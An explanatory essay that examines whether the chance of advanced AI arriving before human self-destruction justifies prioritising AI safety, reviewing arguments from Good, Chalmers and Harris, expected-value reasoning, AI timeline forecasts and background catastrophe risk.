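# Is the prospect of advanced AI before human self-destruction a good reason to prioritise AI safety?

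## The argument and the ideas it rests on

People who work on AI safety try to make the creation and use of very capable artificial intelligence go well. Some do technical research, such as how to train a system to pursue the goals its makers intended. Others test systems for dangerous abilities or draft rules for the companies that build them. One argument for putting this work ahead of other good causes starts from the forecast that, unless humanity destroys itself first, it will probably build AI that surpasses people. Building such AI would shape the long-run future more than almost any other event, so anyone who wants to do as much good as possible should help make it go well.

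Two terms recur in the argument. *Advanced AI* is AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at almost all cognitive work. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Step by step, the argument has five premises:

1. People will build advanced AI unless something stops them.
2. There is a fair chance that nothing stops them first.
3. The arrival of advanced AI would largely settle the long-run future.
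4. The outcome could be bad, and work done now can change it.
5. That change is worth more than what the same resources would achieve elsewhere.

The conclusion is that AI safety work should come first.

A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others. Premises 1 and 2 are forecasts, and together they support a *timing premise* that advanced AI may arrive before humanity destroys itself. Premise 3 is a claim about how history works, and premise 4 is partly an engineering question and partly a political one. Premise 5 is a comparison of AI safety with malaria nets, pandemic defences and everything else that money and talent could go to, and it is the only premise about priority. Someone already sure of it would hardly need the other four, which people give as reasons for believing it.

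Advocates are usually worried about an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A plague that killed nine people in ten would be the worst disaster in history, but it would not count if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, because the loss would not be permanent. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might count, even if it killed no one.

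Many advocates also hold *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Suppose a government can bury toxic waste in a cheap container that will leak after 500 years, or in an expensive one that won't. Someone who cares only about the next century has no reason to pay more, but a longtermist does, because the leak would poison people. Longtermists also expect that far more people may live in the future than live now, which makes the stakes in premise 3 much larger. The argument for AI safety doesn't strictly need longtermism, since an AI catastrophe within a few decades would also kill people alive today.

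### Good's two opinions

The worry is older than the electronic computer. A timeline by the blogger lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, begins with Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would come to rule over people and urged his readers to destroy them all. In 1951 Alan Turing expected that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities and at some stage take control. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good, Turing's fellow wartime codebreaker, described how this could happen quickly if a good enough machine designed a better one, which then designed one better still, and so on. Good thought this might end in utopia or in human extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

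Good's best-known paper on the subject, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected an "intelligence explosion", after which people would not need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the paper nearly always leave out both the opening sentence and the condition about docility.

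Good's opening sentence is nearly the reverse of the modern argument. He wrote during the Cold War, and Barrat reads him as believing that problems such as the nuclear arms race needed better minds than ours. On that reading, the danger of self-destruction was a reason to build the machine early.

Good seems to have changed his mind. Barrat reports that in 1998, when Good received an award from the IEEE Computer Society, he submitted a short third-person biography. In it he recalled his sentence about survival and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. The evidence is specific but comes from a single source. Barrat quotes from a copy that Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave him, and says nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. The IEEE Computer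 Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* confirms the award and the year, but the fuller biography the society has published does not include the passage.

A third remark of Good's, from 1970, has been the most enduring. He wrote that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to consider the possibility. He wanted an association to discuss the safeguards.

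### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea into an argument with explicit steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, a lower bar than advanced AI as defined above. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are these:

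- There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes from these premises that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument itself doesn't imply a near date. Chalmers did think human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but that was a separate opinion.

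He defends the first premise in two ways. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence with no foresight at all, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it faster. For the second premise he argues that people can improve most of the methods likely to produce AI, such as machine learning, and that an improved method will yield a more intelligent machine. (Copying a brain is an exception, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original.)

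The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is right, each generation of machines exceeds the last by at least some fixed step, and enough steps add up to superintelligence. If it is wrong, the explosion may stall. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 percent gain that leads to a 5 percent gain and then to one of 2.5 percent. If the gains keep halving, the total never exceeds about 21 percent. He doubts that returns shrink like this, because small differences in design ability among humans seem to have large effects. Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This comparison is suggestive, but because it is between people, it is weak evidence about machines well beyond them.

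### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers uses the term *defeater* for anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of resources. A nuclear war, for example, might set technology back enormously. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, where people do not want to build the machines, and active prevention, where they deliberately stop others from doing so. For example, people might decide that superintelligence was a bad idea and forbid the research.

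The definition of "defeater" has to be narrow. If it covered anything that would prevent superintelligence, then "absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence" would mean only that there will be superintelligence unless there isn't, which Chalmers notes would make his conclusion near-trivial. Premise 1 of the argument for AI safety needs the same kind of restriction. "People will build advanced AI unless something stops them" is an interesting claim only if "something" excludes the task being beyond human ability. A sceptic who thinks it is beyond us therefore rejects the premise.

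Chalmers judged motivational defeaters more likely than a global war or a technological accident that ended progress for good, though he could not rule out either of those. He was also unsure that prevention could work indefinitely. He discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the US government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power would then develop advanced AI first.

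This leaves almost entirely open the second premise of the argument for AI safety, that there is a fair chance nothing stops people before they build advanced AI. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers considers the philosopher Jesse Prinz's suggestion that disease, environmental destruction or weapons may destroy humanity before any intelligence explosion. "Perhaps so, perhaps not," he answers, and says he is content with the limited conclusion that superintelligence will come if nothing prevents it. That is reasonable for his purposes, but anyone deciding where to put money or a career needs to know how likely it is that something will prevent it.

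### Harris's two doors

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris gave the argument its popular form. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, Harris (2015) wrote that we need only keep producing better computers, and that we will, "unless we destroy ourselves or meet our end some other way". His TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016), asked the audience to picture two doors. Behind one, progress in building intelligent machines stops. Harris suggested that a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact could cause this. He said something would have to "destroy civilization as we know it" to permanently stop people from improving their technology. Behind the other door, people keep improving their machines until the machines are smarter than people and begin to improve themselves.

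He bases this on three assumptions: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will keep improving their machines, and humans are not near the peak of possible intelligence. If these hold, he argues, the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will eventually produce machines smarter than humans.

Harris's serious examples of what could lie behind the first door are all disasters, whereas Chalmers's list also includes people choosing to stop. Harris sets that possibility aside because he thinks intelligence is too valuable to forgo and there is "no brake to pull". He may be right, but this is a prediction about politics, and Chalmers thought defeaters of this kind were the most likely. Harris's claim that progress would have to stop permanently is better supported. A war that ruined the world's laboratories for two centuries would delay advanced AI but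 would not affect the rest of his argument.

Harris also doesn't say how likely we are to destroy ourselves before building advanced AI. "We will build it unless we destroy ourselves" is a conditional, and it would still be true if the chance of destroying ourselves first were 90 percent. The chance of ever building advanced AI would then be at most 10 percent. Many people find the conditional obvious, and they can easily feel that they have also learned something about the odds.

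### From attention to priority

Good, Chalmers and Harris asked for rather little. Good wanted an association. Harris recommended that more people think about the problem, and proposed something like a Manhattan Project to study how to avoid an arms race and build the technology in line with human interests. Among Chalmers's commentators, Drew McDermott thought that environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war deserved more attention than an intelligence explosion, and Daniel Dennett said the same of our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that one topic can be more important than another without making the other unimportant. If there is even a 1 percent chance of an intelligence explosion in the next century, he wrote, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it, which leaves thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment.

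That is a good answer to someone who wants nobody to work on AI, but it doesn't support putting AI first, because premise 5 needs the ranking that Chalmers dismisses. By his standard, the world may already have done enough. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* puts the number of people working on the most important challenges from AI at a few thousand. That is well over ten times the hundred people he chose, although he chose that number for a chance of only 1 percent.

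The stronger conclusion appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay by Lukas Gloor, last updated in 2019. The Center mainly aims to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Gloor argues that altruists should concentrate on futures in which AI plays an important role, partly because he thinks the good they could do in any other future is "capped" by comparison. He wants them to choose projects by their long-term consequences, above all by the difference those projects could make to futures that superintelligent AI controls. Despite the essay's title, he does not want everyone to do technical work on AI, or even to think about AI directly. He leaves to further study whether targeted or broad efforts would best improve such futures.

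80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on their careers, ranks the challenges of advanced AI as the most pressing problems facing humanity. It argues that AI could replace human labour in some of the most economically valuable fields, which could transform society as the plough and the steam engine did, but much faster. It also argues that such rapid change would bring existential risks, and that work on those risks is tractable but neglected. This argument has no premise about self-destruction. The organisation adds that people can have reason to worry without accepting all of it, since a far narrower system could help someone design a biological weapon. So a person can reject the timing premise in its popular form and still have reasons to work on AI safety.

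### Why a huge and likely event need not be a priority

Even if premises 1 to 3 are true, they do not establish what anyone should do. For example, in about seven billion years, the sun will almost certainly expand and end any life still on Earth. No one can prevent this, and it will settle the planet's future. But it would be absurd for a charity to make it the first priority, because nothing the charity does this year will change the outcome. If people or their successors are still around, they will have billions of years to leave.

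In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Ben Garfinkel (2018) accepts that AI will probably change the world a great deal but doubts that this alone is a reason to work on it. He asks what an individual early in the history of electricity, the steam engine, the wheel or steel could have done to have a lasting and foreseeably good effect on the world. It is very hard to think of anything. An advocate can reply that AI differs from the steam engine because it may have goals of its own, which someone has to choose. This reply is a reason to believe premise 4, but it needs its own evidence.

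Premise 3 also doesn't establish which work people should choose. Magnus Vinding, who writes about reducing suffering, has since argued this point. His *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) critiques Gloor's essay paragraph by paragraph. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, he writes that "a future dominated by AI" could mean that machine learning software is in power, that copies of human brains are, or that humans remain in charge while gradually adding implants to their own heads. The phrase is therefore compatible with several quite different practical plans.

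*Expected value* is the standard tool for bringing the premises together. To calculate it, multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the answers. A rescue plan with a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 10 lives, so by this measure it beats a plan that is certain to save 8. In a simplified form, the expected gain from one more unit of safety work is

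gain = *p* × *r* × *d* × *V*

where *p* is the chance that advanced AI arrives before anything stops it, *r* is the chance that its arrival then goes badly, *d* is the share of that risk which the extra work removes, and *V* is the value lost if things go badly. Take some invented numbers. If *p* is 0.5, *r* is 0.1, and a million dollars removes one millionth of the risk, then the million dollars buys one twenty-millionth of *V*.

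The timing premise affects only *p* in this product. If new evidence made the arrival of advanced AI certain, *p* would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the gain would double. Certainty that the arrival would go badly would raise *r* from 0.1 to 1 and multiply the gain by ten. The estimates of *d* and *V* can change the gain much more. Reasonable people could disagree about *d* by a factor of a thousand, and if *d* is zero, as it is for the sun, the gain is zero however certain the event. Even a large gain is a good reason to prioritise AI safety only if it exceeds what the million dollars would achieve elsewhere.

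Because *d* and *V* are so hard to estimate, people who compare causes often use a rougher test with three parts. *Scale* is the size of the problem, *tractability* is how much of it extra effort would solve, and *neglectedness* is how little money and labour it already attracts. If one disease kills a million people a year and occupies 50,000 researchers, while another kills 100,000 and occupies 50, the next researcher may well save more lives by working on the second. That choice depends on *marginal value*, the good done by one more unit of money or labour. Premises 1 to 3 concern scale. The 80,000 Hours estimate of a few thousand people is evidence of neglectedness, but it doesn't establish tractability, since a field can be small because it is hard to make progress in.

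Advocates' own doubts also tend to be about premise 5. *Longtermists should work on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses more than 75 percent confidence that longtermists should strongly consider working on AI or on things that will improve its development. It says the main point that could overturn this conclusion is how the danger from biological risks compares with the danger from AI.

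### "May", "probably" and "soon"

People making the argument often fail to distinguish three claims: that advanced AI *may* come before humanity destroys itself, that it *probably* will, and that it will come *soon*. Prioritising AI safety doesn't require all three to be true.

The argument needs a number for *p*, and that number has to be large enough, given the other factors, for safety work to beat the alternatives. "May" is too weak if it means only that something is possible, since a large asteroid may strike next week, but "probably" is stronger than the argument requires. Good in 1970 and Chalmers forty years later both reasoned from a small chance and large stakes, and they were right to do so with respect to *p*. If *p* is 0.1 rather than 0.5, the gain is a fifth as large, which could still exceed the gain from any alternative.

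The role of "soon" in the argument is less clear. Harris calls it a "total non sequitur" to answer worries about AI by saying it is 50 or 100 years away, because we have no idea how long it will take to create the conditions for building it safely. Gloor makes the same argument for starting early, which counts against the view that nobody should begin yet. But the date still affects the calculation in at least two ways. If advanced AI is far off, some other catastrophe has more time to come first, which lowers *p*. Later researchers, who will know what the machines look like, could also do some of the work better, which may lower *d* for work done today.

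*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether a 10 percent chance of transformative AI this decade justifies current efforts, and answers "not necessarily". It argues that this depends on how likely AI is to arrive in later decades, the yearly risk of other catastrophes, and how much long-term harm those catastrophes would do by comparison. Someone who gives AI a 10 percent chance this decade and almost none afterwards should plan quite differently from someone who gives it 10 percent this decade and 80 percent by 2100, though both can truthfully say that advanced AI may arrive before humanity destroys itself.

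## How soon advanced AI may arrive

Forecasters use several methods to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Some survey AI researchers, who know the technology well but may forecast poorly. Others run panels of experts and people with a good record of predicting other events, and question them every few months. A few build models that extrapolate some measure of progress, such as the computing power companies use to train AI or the speed of their research. The results differ by decades. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of these methods, prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s early this year, while the latest large survey of researchers had a median of 2047.

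Many of these dates are *conditional forecasts*, which assume some condition, such as science continuing without major disruption. Suppose a bus company says there is a 50 percent chance that the bus will arrive by noon if the road stays open. A passenger can't tell from this figure whether the bus will arrive before a flood closes the road, because the figure assumes no flood. Similarly, a date for advanced AI that assumes no catastrophe is not enough on its own to determine whether AI or a catastrophe will come first.

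### What the surveys assume

The dates people quote most often come from AI Impacts, a research group. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is harder to meet than advanced AI because it includes physical work and cost. The 1,714 answers combined gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50 percent date at 2060.

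Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A nuclear war that destroyed the world's universities would be such a disruption, so the 2047 date doesn't take the risk of self-destruction into account. A researcher who thought such a war was certain in 2030 and one who thought it was impossible could both have answered 2047. The date is therefore some evidence for premise 1, that people will build advanced AI unless something stops them, but no evidence that AI will come before self-destruction.

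Grace and colleagues also asked 774 respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116. The second date is roughly 70 years later than the equivalent date for every task, which is odd because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. A gap also appeared in their surveys of 2016 and 2022, and the researchers don't know its cause. One possible cause is that the question about occupations did not include an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted, so some respondents may have allowed for disasters. The respondents had also just thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Others may have estimated when employers would use the machines, although the question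 was about when the machines would be able to do the work.

The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought machine intelligence had a 50 percent chance of arriving, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead. The 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. The researchers did not know which was more accurate, so the published date of 2047 gives the two equal weight.

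Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, also notes that each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method, partly because the group described its 2022 survey too briefly. She and her colleagues accept, however, that AI experts may not be skilled at forecasting AI. The survey is best read as a record of what researchers believed in late 2023, and anyone who cites the 2047 date should also cite the 2116 one.

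### A panel that leaves room for catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel answered questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026 about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

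- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

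The 80 percent figure seems to account for catastrophe already. As the institute describes the question, it contains no instruction to assume that science continues. A panellist who expected a war to end civilisation in 2035 should therefore have given a low number, since there would be no AGI and no panel to recognise it. The other 20 percent has to cover everything that could prevent a majority from agreeing that AGI exists, including a catastrophe, a deliberate halt, a technical dead end or a dispute over the definition. So the median expert, if consistent, gives self-destruction before AGI at most a 20 percent chance this century. But the figure is weak evidence about the risk of war or plague, because it doesn't show how much thought panellists gave to either.

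The median year assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so headlines that experts expect AGI by 2050 overstate the forecast. Multiplying the conditional chances by the 80 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives an overall chance of 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60 percent by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). The overall chance passes 50 percent in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median year and the median probability may come from different people.

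Panellists were predicting the panel's opinion, which also affects what their answers mean. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panellists would say that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030, and the average expert answered 23 percent. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but the institute corrected the wording after criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it had posted *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share of people who will agree with a claim can differ greatly from the probability that the claim is true. For example, someone who is 90 percent sure that a coin is fair may expect all the other observers to call it fair. The 2026 question is closer to an ordinary forecast because panellists estimate the probability that a majority will agree.

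### The November 2026 revisions

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. The group has since built a mathematical model of this process.

The model originally relied on *time horizons*. An AI's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that this method has large weaknesses. Nobody knows how long the horizon must be before a company could do without human programmers, and people disagree about whether its growth will speed up. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers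 at AI companies. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles. For example, suppose AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months. After 18 months it will have grown to 4, so engineers will be five times as fast.

In August 2026 these methods had moved the group's dates only slightly. Three months later its members changed their minds, mainly because of a study by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, using internal data and staff interviews. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news account from 凤凰网, describes the findings. METR combined many test results into one score and estimated that, since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5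 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave central estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as before. This counts 80 percent of an extra 0.9, or about 0.7, on top of the old rate. Even the group member who expected the fastest progress had a model that gave less than a 4 percent chance of an effect this large by November 2026.

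All the authors now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to this report's definition of advanced AI.

These dates come from several methods. Assuming that the recent pace continues without speeding up further puts the arrival of the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty is treated. Extrapolating from staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Among only those runs of the full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

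These results are less independent than they look. The last takes METR's estimate as given, and another extrapolates figures that Anthropic published about how much of its own research it has automated. METR also says that the 80 percent is a guess. If AI accounted for 20 percent of the extra speed instead, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report. The strongest point in the forecast's favour is that the first method assumes only that the recent pace holds for another year, with no further speed-up from AI.

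This forecast is also conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it leaves out one of Chalmers's defeaters, the decision to stop. Its authors want the industry to pause, so they are forecasting what will happen if companies ignore them. They don't similarly assume that there will be no war or disease, but that assumption would hardly matter over so short a period.

### What current systems can do

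Some of the clearest recent results are in mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had already solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers, the best score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent in September 2026.

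These systems do not yet meet the definition of advanced AI. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof, so a system can try many times and find out when it has succeeded. A computer cannot check a hiring decision or a legal strategy in this way.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about ordinary work. It draws on more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how well AI did text-based tasks from their own occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in mid-2024 to over 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. "Success" here means work of barely sufficient quality, far below that of the best human expert. On the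 other hand, the measurements end before most of the acceleration that METR found.

### Why the dates differ

| Forecast | What has to happen | What it assumes | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Nothing stated about disruption | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
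| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80% | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers replace the best human ones | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different thresholds. An AI that can run a research laboratory might still be unable to wire a house, so it could exist long before machines can do every occupation. But thresholds can't explain why the AI Futures Project expects advanced AI so much sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will beat *top* experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, while the panel's median date for the lower standard of the 90th percentile is 2050. The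 panel's requirements about price and commercial availability might add a few years, but most of the gap must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

Much of that disagreement is about whether AI will speed up AI research. If it does, each generation of systems will help to build the next one sooner, and forecasts that extrapolate the old trend will predict advanced AI too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 percent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters. The report also describes reasons for doubt. Researchers have to deal with vague goals, and it takes them a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improves a model. Even if AI writes code ten times as fast, researchers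 will still have to wait for experiments that need a month to run.

People's views on this vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them, but almost all their colleagues expect rapid progress. The METR study is valuable because an outside organisation tried to measure what company staff had been describing. The institute's panel answered six months before METR published the study, so some panellists might now give earlier dates.

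Forecasters also differ in how much time they allow for adoption. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. They found that 69 percent of the firms used AI, yet about nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Anyone who counts AI as advanced only once it does most jobs should therefore expect a later date. Adoption matters less for the timing premise, because a company could have advanced AI in its own data centres, with all the dangers that might bring, before other firms had changed how they work.

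### How earlier forecasts have done

Many forecasts have predicted advances in AI too early. In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted one as a success, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than most.

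More systematic comparisons, however, suggest that most forecasts for the past two years underestimated AI progress. Todd, who argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, checked forecasts from several groups against what happened over 18 months. Company leaders slightly overestimated the pace of progress, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated it, AI researchers somewhat underestimated it, and Todd's own forecasts were mostly too slow as well. In late 2025, for example, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026. By Todd's account, it had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

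The largest errors were about mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 survey thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of them, took three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. That forecast was not wrong, but it implied a much longer wait. Todd had put the chance of success by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

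Forecasts of advanced AI may not all be too late by a similar margin. Researchers can score predictions about benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI, within a year or two, but nobody can yet score a prediction about advanced AI. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 did about as well on short-run questions as people who expected it later. The two groups broadly agreed about the next year's test scores but disagreed about how much further AI has to go after it passes the tests, which the scores alone don't settle.

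The AI Futures Project's record shows both kinds of error. *AI 2027* says that 2027 was the team's single most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, then raised this to about 75 percent in July 2026. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) documents that Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to about 2030 that November. The evidence of 2026 then brought his forecasts forward again. He and his colleagues were right to update when the evidence changed, but dates that shift by years within a few months are too unstable to treat as fixed. Anyone choosing a career or a ten-year research programme therefore has to consider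 how it would turn out if advanced AI came in 2028 and also if it came in 2060.

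## The chance that another catastrophe comes first

Most forecasts of advanced AI leave out the risk of a catastrophe, so estimating the chance that AI comes first requires a separate estimate of that risk. The useful measure is a *hazard rate*, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For example, if a type of light bulb has a hazard rate of 10 percent a year, a bulb that has lasted five years has a 10 percent chance of failing in the sixth. *Background risk* is the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes other than advanced AI, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and asteroids. It also includes a plague that terrorists designed with the help of today's AI, since today's AI is not yet advanced AI.

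### Which catastrophes would stop AI

Extinction would prevent people from ever building advanced AI. So would a collapse without recovery, in which the survivors' descendants farmed for as long as the species lasted but never again made a computer chip. Many other terrible disasters would not prevent it. If civilisation collapsed and then recovered, for example, people might build advanced AI a few centuries later than they otherwise would have, and the disaster might also change who built it.

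A nuclear war could easily have this last effect. Forecasters brought together by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022 noted that a war between great powers would probably hit the Northern Hemisphere harder than the Southern, and that nobody would have much reason to bomb remote Pacific islands. Most leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so a war could ruin the AI industry and still leave billions of people alive. A country such as Brazil or Australia might then eventually build advanced AI, and it is hard to know whether it would take more care or less.

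In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk that updates his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord says there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war with current arsenals to human extinction, and that he knows of no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. Such a war might still do either. Smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests, an effect called nuclear winter, and nobody has been able to test the models of it. Some of the institute's forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

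Recovery is even harder to study because no worldwide industrial civilisation has ever collapsed. Survivors could learn from books and copy existing machines, and they would know that computers were possible. But their ancestors would already have extracted the most accessible coal and oil.

### Why natural risk has a ceiling

Humans have survived natural hazards for roughly 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, which limits how dangerous those hazards can be. If they had a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 1 in 500 million. At 0.1 percent per century, the chance would be about 14 percent, which is too high to rule out that rate.

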